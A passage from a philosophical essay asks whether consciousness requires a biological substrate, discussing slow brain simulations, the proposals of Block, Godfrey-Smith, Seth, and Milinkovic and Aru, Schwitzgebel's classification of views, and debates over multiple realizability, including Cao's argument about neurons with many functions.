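Mogensen observes that if everything slowed down together, we presumably wouldn't notice. On one theory he discusses, time seems to pass slowly when our thoughts speed up relative to the events we perceive, and quickly when our thoughts slow down. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the few seconds before the car stopped felt like five minutes. On this theory, the student's thoughts were racing while the car moved at its usual speed. The slow brain in the slow virtual world has no such mismatch, so if it has experiences, time should seem to pass normally.

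The slow brain would say that it felt fine whether or not it felt anything, because slowing every step equally doesn't change any of its answers. So no interview could reveal a minimum speed for consciousness. We have to judge the claim that there is one by whether anyone can give a good reason for it.

The order-and-proportion claim also depends on which kind of time is meant, because a program runs in wall-clock time but keeps track of its own simulated time. If an operator paused the slow twin for a century between two steps, this would ruin the proportions in wall-clock time but not in simulated time, and the program would then carry on exactly as before. A living neuron can't be paused like that because its voltage would leak away during the delay, whereas a simulated leak stops when the program is paused.

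A computational functionalist will probably say that only simulated time matters, because an algorithm is usually defined by its steps and not their durations. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) note in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* that adding a timing requirement would break with the letter of computational functionalism, though arguably not with its spirit. A functionalist can also restrict the claim. *Is the mind a program?*, an essay that goes on to examine the view critically, defines a "practical" version that covers only simulations running as fast as the real world, so accepting it doesn't commit anyone to a position on the slow twin.

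Stranger results follow if the order of the computations doesn't matter either. A commenter on Pruss's blog post *timeless flow of consciousness* (2020) assumes, plausibly, that if an experience of green follows one of red in your day, green must also follow red in any stream of experience exactly like yours. The commenter argues that computationalism must be false because it would allow a system to do the computations for green without first doing those for red. For example, a computer might guess the brain's state at noon, simulate the afternoon from there, and only then simulate the morning and find that the guess was right.

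A functionalist can reply that in this case the system's morning states don't cause its afternoon states, so it lacks the causal organisation of a brain. The slow twin doesn't have this problem, because each of its states still causes the next, in the same order as in the fast machine.

Slowness alone gives us little reason to deny that the twin has experiences. This weakens Dennett's 1994 argument, which depends on there being a task that is critical for consciousness and that a slow system cannot perform. Some tasks clearly have deadlines, such as catching a ball or escaping a predator, but a dreamer has experiences without performing them. This doesn't prove that the twin is conscious, and someone who thinks that the chemistry itself matters will still say that beer cans feel nothing at any speed.

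## Which biological processes might contribute more than speed?

If slowness alone doesn't rule out experience, anyone who thinks brain chemistry matters to consciousness needs to identify what it contributes besides speed. Since Searle, philosophers and neuroscientists have proposed candidates including the constant switching between electrical and chemical signals, the electrical rhythms that spread across the brain, the body's regulation of itself, and a way of computing that ordinary computers don't use. None of these is fast by electronic standards, so if one of them matters to consciousness, speed is probably not the reason.

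### Switching between electricity and chemistry

In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, a 2026 opinion article in Trends in Cognitive Sciences, Block complains that most leading theories of consciousness describe a role and assume that anything filling it will be conscious. He thinks the mechanisms that carry out the brain's computations, which he calls subcomputational, might matter too.

Block's main candidate is the way neurons switch between electrical spikes and chemical transmitters. A signal passing along a chain of ten neurons crosses nine synapses and changes form twice at each one, or 18 times in all. He told Carroll that the importance of this switching was "just a speculation".

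Block takes this idea seriously because he thinks we can only judge whether other beings are conscious by extrapolating from ourselves. If we extrapolate from our computations, a clever machine is more likely to be conscious than a bee. If we extrapolate from the mechanisms underneath, the bee is more likely. Block told Carroll he would give each approach a probability of 50 per cent. Even on his figure, the switching between signals would get only part of the 50 per cent for mechanisms, which include everything from ion channels to blood flow.

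Block's evidence for this mechanism comes from comb jellies, transparent sea animals that swim by beating rows of tiny hairs. In 2023 the biologist Pawel Burkhardt and his colleagues used electron microscopes to reconstruct part of the nervous system of a young comb jelly. They found that the neurons in the net beneath its skin were fused within one continuous membrane, so a signal could spread through the net without crossing a synapse. The animal did have chemical synapses between the net and other kinds of cell, such as those that move the hairs.

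Block calls the comb jelly's nervous system purely electrical, apart from its connections to the senses and the organs of movement. He told Carroll that comb jellies were an evolutionary dead end, whereas animals with electrochemical nervous systems gave rise to much more complex descendants, including us. He suggests that electrochemical nervous systems may have led to consciousness.

Calling the comb jelly nerve net "purely electrical" is probably too strong. Burkhardt's team studied the net's anatomy and did not record its signals. Comb jelly neurons also make neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift to other cells and affect them without a synapse. "Dead end" is also misleading, as a commenter on Carroll's episode pointed out, because comb jellies have survived for more than half a billion years and complexity isn't a goal of evolution.

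Biologists also disagree about where comb jellies belong on the animal family tree. In 2023 Darrin Schultz and colleagues compared which genes sit together on the chromosomes of different animals. Some groups of genes that lie on separate chromosomes in comb jellies, and in the single-celled relatives of animals, have merged and mixed in sponges and all the other animals they compared. Mixed genes are very unlikely to separate back into their original groups, so the team concluded that comb jellies branched off first. But a 2025 analysis of gene sequences by Jacob Steenwyk and Nicole King put sponges first. Block acknowledged to Carroll that the question was unsettled.

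What we can learn from comb jellies depends on whether they or sponges branched off first from other animals. Sponges have no neurons, so if comb jellies branched off first, neurons may have evolved twice, and comb jellies may show what happens to a lineage that never had chemical synapses between its neurons. If sponges branched off first, neurons could have evolved just once, and the comb jellies' fused nerve net might be a later change in animals whose ancestors had ordinary synapses. Either way, comb jellies are a single lineage that differs from ours in many other ways, so we can't tell whether their nerve net kept them simple.

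If chemical synapses did make complex animals possible, learning might be the reason. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney who is sympathetic to biological views of consciousness, makes this point about Block's proposal in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023). He says that a purely electrical nervous system might be very fast but would be hard to rewire through experience, because chemical synapses are a good way of changing connections. A brain that only broadcast chemicals could work well in a simple animal that didn't need to react quickly. Complex animals need both speed and learning, so a mixture of electricity and chemistry may be close to inevitable for them. All the animals we think are conscious would then have the mixture, whether or not it contributes to their experience.

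Block considers this explanation, and also the possibility that chemical synapses matter because they let one neuron inhibit another. But he admits that electrical synapses can inhibit too, according to *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post about his article. The post's main objection, which it credits to the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, is that Block says something about electrochemical signalling might produce experience, but not what it is or how it would do so. Block also accepts that the particular ions don't matter, which makes it harder to see why ions have to carry the signal at all.

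A reader of the post suggested that neurotransmitters might play a key role in consciousness, since psychedelic drugs resemble them and can transform a person's experience. The author replied that these drugs also change which neurons fire, so anything else that changed the firing in the same way might have the same effect. The drugs therefore don't show that the chemistry contributes anything beyond its effects on firing.

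The post also argues that anything that realizes a functional role has a role of its own at a lower level. An ion channel's role, for example, is to let current through when the voltage rises. On this view, Block and the functionalists disagree only about how finely functional roles must be specified. Block might not object to this, since he already allows for a silicon device with similar mechanisms.

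He responds to the demand for a mechanism by saying that finding one will take a breakthrough, and that nobody will look for one if they assume it isn't needed. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it gives us no reason to expect it to succeed.

Block has raised a worry much like Dennett's. In a reply to the philosopher Michael Tye, which Godfrey-Smith quotes, Block mentioned transmitters that seep slowly into the fluid around neurons and molecules that pass directly between cells. He said such processes might be "difficult or impossible to simulate in real time in a small space". But he set the worry aside by assuming that chips could do everything required of them, because he thinks we could still ask whether the chips had experiences.

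### The storm inside a cell

Godfrey-Smith's view has two parts, one about the chemistry of all living cells and one about the electrical activity of nervous systems. *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* begins with metabolism, the reactions by which a cell takes in energy and materials and uses them to maintain itself. These reactions happen in water at a scale of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), where matter behaves very differently from the parts of an everyday machine. Water molecules strike each large molecule trillions of times a second. The forces on a working part of the cell are much stronger than any it can exert, so it works by making some of the random movements around it slightly more likely than others, rather than by simply pushing things into place.

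Godfrey-Smith takes the name "molecular storm" for this from the biophysicist Peter Hoffmann. Hoffmann argues that devices like those in cells can run entirely by themselves only at this scale, because forms of energy convert easily into one another there and the parts move without anyone driving them. Life would have had great difficulty starting at any other scale, though Godfrey-Smith allows that once life exists, someone might build artificial systems that work differently.

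Godfrey-Smith connects metabolism to the mind through bacteria, which sense their surroundings and respond in ways that keep them alive. For example, a bacterium can switch on the genes for digesting a sugar when that sugar is present and a better one is absent. This is a simple logical operation, so he concedes that someone could say that computation is what matters and life is incidental. He answers that the bacterium's logic serves a purpose, because it helps keep the bacterium alive, and that logical operations without such a purpose would be a different sort of thing. He calls what bacteria do "proto-cognitive" and doesn't claim that they feel anything.

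Godfrey-Smith uses the molecular storm inside cells to weaken an old argument against materialism. In the eighteenth century, Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill that we could walk around inside. He said we would see parts pushing one another, but nothing that could explain a perception. Godfrey-Smith replies that a cell enlarged in this way would look nothing like a mill, and that we have no reliable intuitions about what such a place could produce.

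This is a good reason to distrust Leibniz's intuition. But the same reasoning applies to a microchip. Few of us have any idea what it would be like to walk around inside one, so we can't tell by imagining it that it couldn't produce experience. The storm also occurs in yeast and liver cells, so it can't by itself explain why some living things are conscious and others presumably aren't.

A brain needs its metabolism from moment to moment. People lose consciousness within about ten seconds if blood stops reaching their brain. But neurons that run out of oxygen also stop signalling normally, so this doesn't show whether experience needs the metabolism itself or only the signalling it powers.

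### Brain rhythms

Godfrey-Smith's claims about nervous systems are easier to test than the rest of his view. In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, Godfrey-Smith (2026) distinguishes two kinds of electrical activity in the brain. Cells send spikes to one another, and ions also move back and forth across the membranes of huge numbers of cells in a slower, more diffuse, coordinated rhythm. Doctors can record these rhythms from outside the skull with an electroencephalogram (EEG). Spikes and rhythms affect each other, but Godfrey-Smith says the rhythms are more than a blurred view of the spikes. He conjectures that felt experience depends on both together.

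Brain rhythms change when a person falls asleep, goes under anaesthetic or starts to pay attention, but they might still be a by-product. Oscillating things tend to synchronise, as pendulum clocks do when they hang on the same wall, so large groups of neurons might synchronise without this serving any function. Godfrey-Smith also considers the possibility that the rhythms help to keep the brain's activity under control but contribute nothing to what a person thinks or feels.

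He finds evidence against both possibilities in flies. In 2003 Bruno van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan moved a shape past a fly and recorded beta activity (20 to 30 cycles a second) and a slower wave in its brain. The beta activity, unlike the slower wave, depended on what the shape was and on whether the fly associated it with a reward. When the fly was in a sleep-like state, the beta response shrank a great deal while the slower wave hardly changed.

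In 2020 Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates, so that the flicker in a fly's brain activity revealed which object it was attending to. Flies normally prefer the larger object. The experimenters taught flies to associate the smaller one with reward by using light to switch on a reward circuit in the brain. Afterwards, when a fly saw both objects, it was more likely to attend to the smaller one, and its beta rhythm synchronized with that object's flicker.

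Similar rhythms occur in octopuses, bees and, in a simple form, animals like jellyfish, which have no brain and probably no experience. The rhythms might therefore be just a general feature of nervous systems. Godfrey-Smith replies that their link to attention, sleep and anaesthesia is also widespread. That would be surprising if the rhythms had no function, unless they were a by-product of whatever causes attention and sleep.

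To rule out the possibility that the rhythms are only a by-product, experimenters need to change them and see what happens. Godfrey-Smith mentions experiments in which people did better at memory tasks when a device on their scalp pushed a slow rhythm into closer synchrony. In 2011, Costas Anastassiou and colleagues found that electric fields as weak as those the brain produces could shift the timing of spikes in slices of rat brain. So the rhythms probably do something. But these experiments measured memory and spike timing rather than consciousness, and if a rhythm affected consciousness only by changing when neurons fire, it would matter because of the firing.

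Strong rhythms are also not enough for consciousness. Some of the largest and most synchronised brain waves occur in deep sleep, after which people often report having had no experience, and in epileptic seizures that make people unconscious. Godfrey-Smith still needs to specify which rhythms matter.

Godfrey-Smith also argues from what experience is like. At any moment, a person's experience includes what they are attending to, along with background sounds, their mood, how tired they are and how their body feels. He thinks activity that spreads across the whole brain, and that many influences can alter at once, is well suited to explain this. But things without experience can also reflect many influences at once. The price of wheat, for example, depends on rain, war and the cost of fuel.

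A computer program can calculate how the brain's rhythms would change, but Godfrey-Smith says that the computer would not have those rhythms itself. A machine with those rhythms would need new hardware, with something like cell membranes in its parts, and the sizes and shapes of those parts would affect its rhythms. The machine might not have to be alive. The BrainScaleS-2 chip, which has electronic neurons, partly resembles such a machine, but its currents run along separate wires, whereas the currents around biological neurons flow through a shared fluid.

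### Bodily regulation and self-production

Seth gives the body a larger role. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critical essay, calls his article probably the most developed case for biological naturalism. His argument moves from perception down to the chemistry of the cell in three steps.

Seth starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain is always guessing what causes the signals from its senses and corrects its guesses when the signals differ from what it predicted. On this theory, what a person sees is the brain's best guess about what is there. Seth applies the theory to signals from inside the body, such as those for heartbeat, blood pressure and temperature. The brain predicts these signals mainly to control them, because the animal will die if they go too far from their proper values. In his view, emotions and moods are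 what this regulation feels like, and they underlie all our other experiences.

The final step in Seth's argument is that a body needs regulating because it is alive. A living cell makes its own membrane and enzymes, which in turn keep the cell going. Biologists call this self-production autopoiesis. A neuron is always rebuilding itself while it signals, whereas a computer's hardware doesn't have to remake itself to run a program. Seth concludes that the brain's processing can't be cleanly separated from its living material. He doesn't think life has to be carbon-based, and he allows that a machine that is "in some relevant sense alive" could be conscious.

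To connect perception with staying alive, Seth draws on the free energy principle, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In its ambitious form, this says that everything a living thing does serves to reduce surprise. Surprise has a technical meaning here. If an animal's model of the world gives some sensory input a probability p, then

surprise = −log₂ p

so an input with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise and an input with a probability of one in a thousand carries about 10.

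Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, agrees with Seth that biology matters but thinks the principle that animals act to avoid surprise is a mistake. Critics have long objected that such an animal should stay in a dark room. Godfrey-Smith gives a real example, the male funnel-web spider, which can live for years in a den, catching whatever walks past. No female will come to him there, so he has to go out into a much less predictable world to mate. Males that always avoided surprise would leave no offspring.

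In *Being You*, Seth answers the dark room problem by saying that a living thing has to let some things change to keep others the same. For example, an animal must go out for food to keep its blood sugar steady. Godfrey-Smith points out that this doesn't help with the spider, whose body is in good order in the den. He also mentions corals that release their eggs and sperm into the sea all at once. The timing strongly affects whether they reproduce, but a coral never finds out whether it got the timing right, so good timing can't make its future sensations less surprising. He thinks prediction serves action, and that Seth is wrong to treat action as serving prediction.

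Defenders of the principle often reply that evolution builds expectations into an animal. Perhaps the spider in some sense expects to mate, so staying at home would be surprising. But if we credit an animal with whatever expectations its behaviour would fulfil, the principle fits any behaviour and so can't explain why the animal does one thing rather than another.

Godfrey-Smith's objection is compatible with much of Seth's view. Godfrey-Smith accepts that the brain may perceive by predicting, and Seth could still be right that moods are the experience of bodily regulation. But Seth links these ideas through the claim that all of an animal's activity serves prediction. Without that claim, the fact that perception involves prediction doesn't show that perception has anything to do with staying alive.

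Kleiner points out that most of Seth's properties might not be unique to life, and engineers have already built some of them into machines. Programs can perceive by making predictions and correcting their errors, and a robot can monitor its battery and temperature and return to its charger when power runs low. Seth can answer that the robot has little at stake, because its parts will still be there if the battery dies, whereas a body that stops regulating itself soon decays. But this answer relies almost entirely on self-production.

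Since the 1960s, experimenters have given animals drugs that block most protein production in the brain for several hours. The animals stay awake, move about and can still learn a task, though they often fail to remember it the next day. They seem to be conscious, and if they are, experience can continue for hours while much of the brain's self-production has stopped.

Seth could reply that the rest of self-production continues, since the cells still make ATP, run their pumps and repair their membranes. He could also say that a conscious system must produce itself over its lifetime, even if this process sometimes pauses. But experiences change within a fraction of a second, and it's hard to see how they could depend on a process that can largely stop for an afternoon without any obvious effect on them. It seems more likely that self-production supports consciousness indirectly, by keeping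 the brain in working order.

### Computation that can't be separated from its material

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru recently proposed biological computationalism, the view that brains compute in their own way. In a summary in Lifeboat Foundation's *A third path to explain consciousness*, they say the debate is stuck between people who think the right information processing is enough for consciousness and people who think consciousness is inseparable from living bodies. They hope to take something from both positions. They think the brain computes and that consciousness may depend on how it does so.

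Milinkovic and Aru emphasise two features of the brain's computing. First, it mixes discrete events with continuous processes. A spike or the release of a packet of transmitter either happens or doesn't, but voltages, electric fields and chemical concentrations vary smoothly and affect when the next discrete event occurs. Second, the levels of the system can't be separated. In a computer, engineers work hard to stop the physics of a chip from affecting the program, so that a 1 remains a 1 even if the chip warms up or the supply voltage wavers. The same program can therefore run on very different chips. In a brain, a change in temperature or energy supply alters the behaviour of the channels, which alters the spikes, which alters the activity of whole regions, and that activity also affects the channels. They conclude that there is no separate program to move to another machine. They also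 think that the need to save energy has shaped the brain's computing at every level, a point close to Thagard's.

This view doesn't restrict consciousness to living things. A device made of other materials might be conscious if its physical processes computed in this mixed and inseparable way. The view is a version of the enabling claim that doesn't require brain chemistry.

The mixture of discrete and continuous processes may be less of an obstacle to ordinary computers than it appears. A neuron's voltage varies over a range of about 100 millivolts, and the random opening and closing of its channels makes the voltage jitter. If the jitter is a tenth of a millivolt, the neuron can reliably use at most about 1,000 different values, which a computer can represent with 10 binary digits. Computers routinely use 32 or 64. Milinkovic and Aru could correctly reply that a close approximation to a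 continuous process is still not a continuous process, but they would then need a reason to think that experience depends on a difference too small for the neuron to use.

A brain's levels are sometimes easier to separate than some researchers suggest. When Long and Fee cooled part of the brain in songbirds, the physical change affected every level of one circuit, but the song kept its organisation.

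A thunderstorm is also a problem for the proposal, because it has both of the features the proposal emphasizes. It mixes continuous and discrete processes, since air flows continuously while lightning strikes at particular moments. Its scales are inseparable, since the freezing of tiny droplets affects the movement of the whole cloud, which affects the droplets. Milinkovic and Aru will presumably say that the storm isn't conscious because it doesn't compute anything. But then the mixture and the inseparability are at most conditions on how a system computes, rather than what makes it conscious, and nobody has yet shown that a system doing the same computing without them would lose its experience.

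### Two kinds of biological naturalism

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel (2026) sorts views like these by what they imply about a computer that seems conscious. According to what can be called a capacity view, computers of a broadly familiar kind will never have some broad ability that consciousness requires. An ability is broad if we could observe it from outside, or if it depends on a large-scale mechanism such as long-term memory or a capacity to combine words into new sentences. According to a fine-grain view, a computer might match a conscious animal in every such ability and still have no experience, because it lacked some small-scale process.

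Schwitzgebel thinks both views might be true but that their defenders have a lot of work to do. A defender of a capacity view must show that a certain ability is necessary for consciousness and that computers could not realistically have it. The abilities in the leading scientific theories, such as making information available throughout a system, monitoring one's own states or integrating large amounts of information, all look like things a computer could do. He also argues that if frogs are conscious, a capacity view implies that no ordinary computer could ever match a frog in the necessary ability.

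His first objection to fine-grain views is about aliens. The universe is so large that intelligent behaviour has plausibly evolved many times and in many materials. He and the philosopher Jeremy Pober argue that it would be arrogant to suppose that only we, or we and a few others, are lucky enough to have experiences while the rest merely behave as though they do. Once we accept that some different materials can support consciousness, anyone who excludes computer chips has to explain why that difference matters when the others don't.

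This objection works well against someone who insists that consciousness needs our particular proteins. It has less force against Seth and Godfrey-Smith, because neither requires a metabolism like ours, and aliens that evolved would presumably have some kind of metabolism. Seth and Godfrey-Smith can draw the line between things that maintain themselves and things that don't, but they still have to explain why it belongs there, which Seth's three steps were meant to do.

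Schwitzgebel's other objection is that fine-grain views separate consciousness from psychological abilities. If two systems are equally good at learning, talking, cooperating and giving up small rewards for distant goals, but only one is conscious, then consciousness doesn't seem to be needed for any of the things we would expect it to help with. He doesn't rule this out, but he says that anyone who believes it needs to give an argument for it.

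A defender of the fine-grain view can reply that experience might help animals learn and plan even if machines do these things some other way. Similarly, a candle gives light by burning, even though an electric bulb gives light without burning. This reply makes the view less strange than Schwitzgebel suggests, but it doesn't supply the argument he asks for.

He reads Searle as holding a fine-grain view and Block as exploring both fine-grain and capacity views. Block's view would be a capacity view if the switching between signals he describes mattered because it made complex learning possible, but computers already learn complicated things without any chemistry. The fine-grain view also suits Block better because Block thinks a machine might have access consciousness without experience.

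Schwitzgebel classes Godfrey-Smith's view as a capacity view. This seems wrong for Godfrey-Smith's recent work on rhythms, which mostly explores the idea that a computer could be genuinely intelligent without feeling anything. Godfrey-Smith does deny that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and differ in whether they are conscious. But the differences he has in mind include the flow of ions across membranes, which is too detailed to count as a broad ability. So his view is functionalist in spirit, because it concerns what the brain does, and it is also a fine-grain view in Schwitzgebel's sense.

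Schwitzgebel doesn't classify Seth's view. Since Seth separates intelligence from consciousness and doesn't argue that computers must fall short in intelligence, his view is also mainly a fine-grain one. Milinkovic and Aru's view could be either kind. If the brain's mixed style of computing gives animals abilities that no digital computer could match, they hold a capacity view and need to name one of those abilities. Otherwise, they have to answer the same objections as Seth and Godfrey-Smith.

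The speed reply is a capacity view. It holds that consciousness requires the ability to control a body swiftly and intelligently, and that computers are too slow to do this. Dreaming makes it doubtful that consciousness requires this ability, at least during the experience itself. Schwitzgebel agrees that computers are not yet particularly good at behaving in real time in a complex world, but he thinks they are improving and that nobody has given a reason in principle why they should stop. If frogs are conscious, the speed reply is even harder to defend, because its defenders would have to show that other materials are too slow even for a frog's brain, which has roughly 16 million neurons, about 1/5,000 as many as a person's.

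## What would have to be true for consciousness to be substrate independent?

Nobody has shown that any of these biological processes contributes something to consciousness that no other material could. But this doesn't show that the material is irrelevant. For a system without neurons to be conscious because it is organised like a brain, four things have to be true:

1. Whether something is conscious depends on how it is organised and not on what it is made of.
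2. The organisation that matters can exist in another material.
3. The system in question really has that organisation.
4. It runs with whatever timing consciousness needs.

Philosophers usually test the first condition by imagining replacing a person's neurons with chips. People disagree about whether the third condition holds for computers that simulate brains, and whether the fourth holds for copies of a brain that run very slowly.

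Strictly, substrate independence needs only the first condition. But if only living tissue can sustain the right organisation, as Saad's tethered functionalist thinks, substrate independence can be true even though nothing else is conscious.

The first two conditions have to be true at the same level of detail. Systems that match in fine detail also match under any rougher description, but the reverse isn't guaranteed. So the more detail we include in "organisation", the more plausible the first condition becomes and the harder the second is to meet. At the finest level, two systems match only if they have the same particles in the same arrangement. Most people who think experience depends on the state of the brain would accept the first condition at this level, but the second is false because only the same material could match. At the coarsest level, a description includes only a system's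 inputs and outputs. Many materials could then qualify, but it is doubtful that inputs and outputs alone determine whether a system has experiences.

Substrate independence has practical consequences only if both conditions are true at some intermediate grain. Chandaria and colleagues similarly argue that once we grant that experience depends on organisation, the question we can make progress on is which grain matters.

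### Putnam's octopus

In the 1950s several philosophers proposed that sensations are identical to brain processes. Hilary Putnam objected in 1967 that this would require every creature in pain to be in the same physical and chemical state. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises his reasoning, mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be hungry or in pain, but their brains differ so much that they are unlikely to share the same physical state. Reptiles, for example, lack the cortex that mammals have. Putnam called it "overwhelmingly probable" that some psychological states are physically realised in different ways in different creatures.

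Putnam's opponents also thought that laws of nature tied sensations to brain processes, so finding one pain state in every animal on Earth would not have been enough. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains, any physically possible creature that could feel pain, including a silicon robot, would have to be capable of that state. Computers made Putnam's idea easy to accept, because different machines can perform the same operation, such as copying a file, through different physical processes.

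Putnam's animal examples are weaker evidence than they seem that pain doesn't depend on brain chemistry. An octopus has a very different brain from ours, but its neurons also use sodium, potassium and calcium, and it shares many of our transmitters. If octopuses feel pain, then pain doesn't require a human arrangement of neurons, but it might still require neurons. Godfrey-Smith accepts that animals without a cortex can have the features he associates with experience, but he attributes those features to the general biology of nervous systems. To extend the argument from octopuses to silicon, Putnam's followers needed the comparison with computers, which assumes that different materials can produce pain just as they can copy a file.

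### Rough minds and detailed brains

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1997) argued that even the animal examples are weak, because neuroscientists routinely match brain areas across species. Korbinian Brodmann, whose early twentieth-century map of the human cortex is still in use, drew on 55 mammal species and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded. Later researchers identified 32 visual areas in macaques and expected their findings to apply to people. If each species produced vision in its own way, this method ought to fail, but it has been very productive.

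Bechtel and Mundale think the usual examples of different brains sharing a mental state seem convincing because philosophers describe minds roughly and brains in detail. A hungry octopus and a hungry person are in the same state only if "hunger" means little more than whatever makes an animal look for food. They want different foods and look for them in different ways, so detailed descriptions of their hunger would differ, as detailed descriptions of their brains do. An equally rough description of their brains might apply to both. Bechtel and Mundale conclude that if we describe minds and brains at the same level of detail, each kind of mental state will probably correspond to one kind of brain state.

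Their evidence is less suitable than it looks because Brodmann's species were all mammals, which inherited their similar brain areas from a common ancestor. In *Testing Multiple Realizability* (2002), Sungsu Kim argues that inherited similarities are irrelevant and that the useful evidence comes from traits that evolved separately. Octopuses are a better test, because our last common ancestor with them lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple brain.

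It's also unclear what keeping the grain the same would involve. *What is "the grain problem"?*, a post on the Brains blog, lists vision, colour vision and three-colour vision as increasingly fine psychological kinds, but its author struggles to find a similar series for the brain. Moving from a brain area to its cells gives smaller parts, which isn't the same as a more detailed description of the area. Bechtel and Mundale showed that a careless choice of grain can produce a false example, but they didn't provide a way to choose it correctly.

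Polger and Shapiro (2016), in *The Multiple Realization Book*, proposed a more explicit test. Two things realize the same kind in different ways if they meet four criteria:

- One system of classification puts them in the same kind.
- Another system puts them in different kinds.
- The features that separate them in the second system are among those that make them count as the same in the first.
- Their differences go beyond the ordinary variation between members of the kind.

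Polger and Shapiro illustrate this with corkscrews. Two waiter's corkscrews with differently coloured handles fail the third criterion, because colour does nothing to remove a cork. Two whose handles differ slightly in length fail the fourth, because such differences are ordinary variation. A waiter's corkscrew and a winged corkscrew plausibly pass, since their levers work differently.

The test excludes a famous example. Experimenters redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of young ferrets to the auditory cortex, which normally deals with hearing, and the animals could still see. But they saw much less well than normal ferrets, and their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. According to the British Society for the Philosophy of Science's review of *The Multiple Realization Book*, Polger and Shapiro conclude that the two areas don't work in relevantly different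 ways.

Polger and Shapiro judge the evidence for widespread multiple realization to be much weaker than most philosophers suppose. Their book came out before most of the recent progress in artificial intelligence, and McGrath and Russin (2024) say that deep learning now offers the most plausible man-made realizations of sophisticated cognitive functions. A program that translates a letter does at least part of a translator's job, probably in a different way. But nobody can use Polger and Shapiro's test to show that a program has experiences, because the test starts from two things that we already classify as the same, and we don't know whether to classify a chip and a brain as the same with respect to consciousness.

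### Parts with many jobs

Rosa Cao, a philosopher at Stanford, doubts that another material could have a brain's organisation at all. She argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) that a thing's function limits what it can be made of, and that very few materials can perform a function with many requirements. Salt in bread dough, for example, adds flavour, slows the yeast and strengthens the gluten. A baker could replace any one of these effects, but a single substance that had all three to the same degree would have to be very like salt.

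Cao thinks that a neuron's real inputs and outputs include much more than spikes. People who think a chip could replace a neuron often assume that the neuron only receives and sends spikes, which a chip could do, and that the rest of the brain keeps it alive. But ATP, which powers the cell, is also released as a signal by neurons and other brain cells. When ATP breaks down, it produces adenosine, which acts on its own receptors and makes many neurons less active. An artificial neuron that ran on electricity would not need ATP as fuel, but its designer would have to replace these signals. A chemically similar fuel would not solve the problem. Cao notes that neurons also have receptors for guanosine, a close relative of adenosine, but that its effects overlap only partly with adenosine's.

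Many other parts of the brain also have several functions. Nitric oxide, a gas, passes through cell membranes and can affect neurons that have no synapse with its source. It also widens blood vessels, and the vessels themselves release nitric oxide that acts on nerve fibres. Dopamine helps animals learn which actions bring rewards and also affects blood flow in the brain. Astrocytes, star-shaped cells that surround synapses, help regulate them, and in fruit flies directly control some behaviour, such as the startle response. A neuron also keeps changing itself, and Cao counts these changes among its outputs because they alter how the neuron will respond later.

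Evolution makes such overlaps likely. *Is the mind a program?* explains this with the philosopher William Wimsatt's idea of generative entrenchment. A new mechanism evolves by using processes the body already has, rather than as a separate module. An engineer might separate the fuel supply from the signals so that each could be changed on its own, but natural selection exerts no pressure to do so.

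A part that matched a neuron in all these respects would have to absorb and release the same molecules at the same rates and rebuild itself the same way, so it might have to be a neuron.

The natural reply is to imagine replacing the whole brain at once. A completely artificial brain would have no adenosine receptors, so it wouldn't need real adenosine. It would need only a signal related to its other signals as adenosine is to the brain's other chemicals. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the molecules themselves are essential. But Cao can answer that a signal's relations to other signals depend on its physical properties, and that perhaps no other set of materials has the right combination of properties. In her example, the brain's greyish-pink colour has no function, but probably no set of green materials could have exactly the brain's functional properties. If so, a green duplicate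 would be impossible under the actual laws of nature, even though being green wouldn't itself prevent anything from thinking.

Cao thinks that some computer simulations of these interactions may be physically impossible in the time and space available. She points out that simulating two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing, and she cites *Fast Thinking* on the importance of speed. As with Dennett's supposition about molecules, this limit matters only if no simpler calculation would do.

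Cao, who gives the most developed version of the enabling claim, rejects the second condition but does not dispute the first. She says her question is whether the brain's organisation can exist in other materials, and that her argument is compatible with the view that the same organisation always brings the same experience. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, uses this to distinguish her from Block, who thinks biology may contribute something to consciousness besides its function, whereas Cao thinks it matters because it performs a function that nothing else can.

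Cao's argument is stronger against the idea that another material could do everything a human brain does than as an argument about consciousness, which may need only some of those functions. Caffeine blocks adenosine receptors, so coffee changes the role of one of the signals Cao discusses, but it doesn't remove anyone's experience. If bees or frogs are conscious, consciousness doesn't need everything that happens in our brains either. Cao says that her doubts apply mainly to the whole collection of an organism's mental states, and that she is agnostic or even optimistic about copying very specific abilities under restricted conditions. We don't know whether having experiences at all is more like one of those abilities or the whole collection.

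### How close is close enough?

Godfrey-Smith, who credits Cao with persuading him that the biological details might matter, thinks philosophers are wrong to talk of perfect functional duplicates. If a process in an artificial brain takes a millisecond longer than the same process in yours, the two brains are functionally different, though only slightly. He concludes that functional similarity is always a matter of degree, so a claim that two systems have "the same organisation" needs a standard for how similar they must be.

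When Godfrey-Smith presented this view in a talk, the philosopher David Chalmers replied that biological processes are partly random. If a neuron's response to the same input varies, an artificial replacement needs only to stay within the range of that variation, since the neuron might have produced the same result. Godfrey-Smith answered that neurons also change whenever they are used, so small differences add up over time.

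A living brain drifts from the course it would have taken if its noise had been different, and its owner remains conscious throughout. So consciousness can't require a brain to follow one exact course. A copy on another substrate would also drift from the original brain, but this would matter only if it led to a state that a living brain never enters, such as one in which its activity dies out.

### One synapse at three grains

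For example, which materials could serve as a synapse depends on the grain at which we describe it. At the coarsest useful grain, a synapse has a strength, a single number that we multiply by the incoming signal to find the effect on the receiving cell. An adjustable resistor can do this, because the current through it depends on the voltage and the resistance. So can a valve in a water pipe or a number stored in a computer. The artificial neural networks behind today's language models have connections of this kind.

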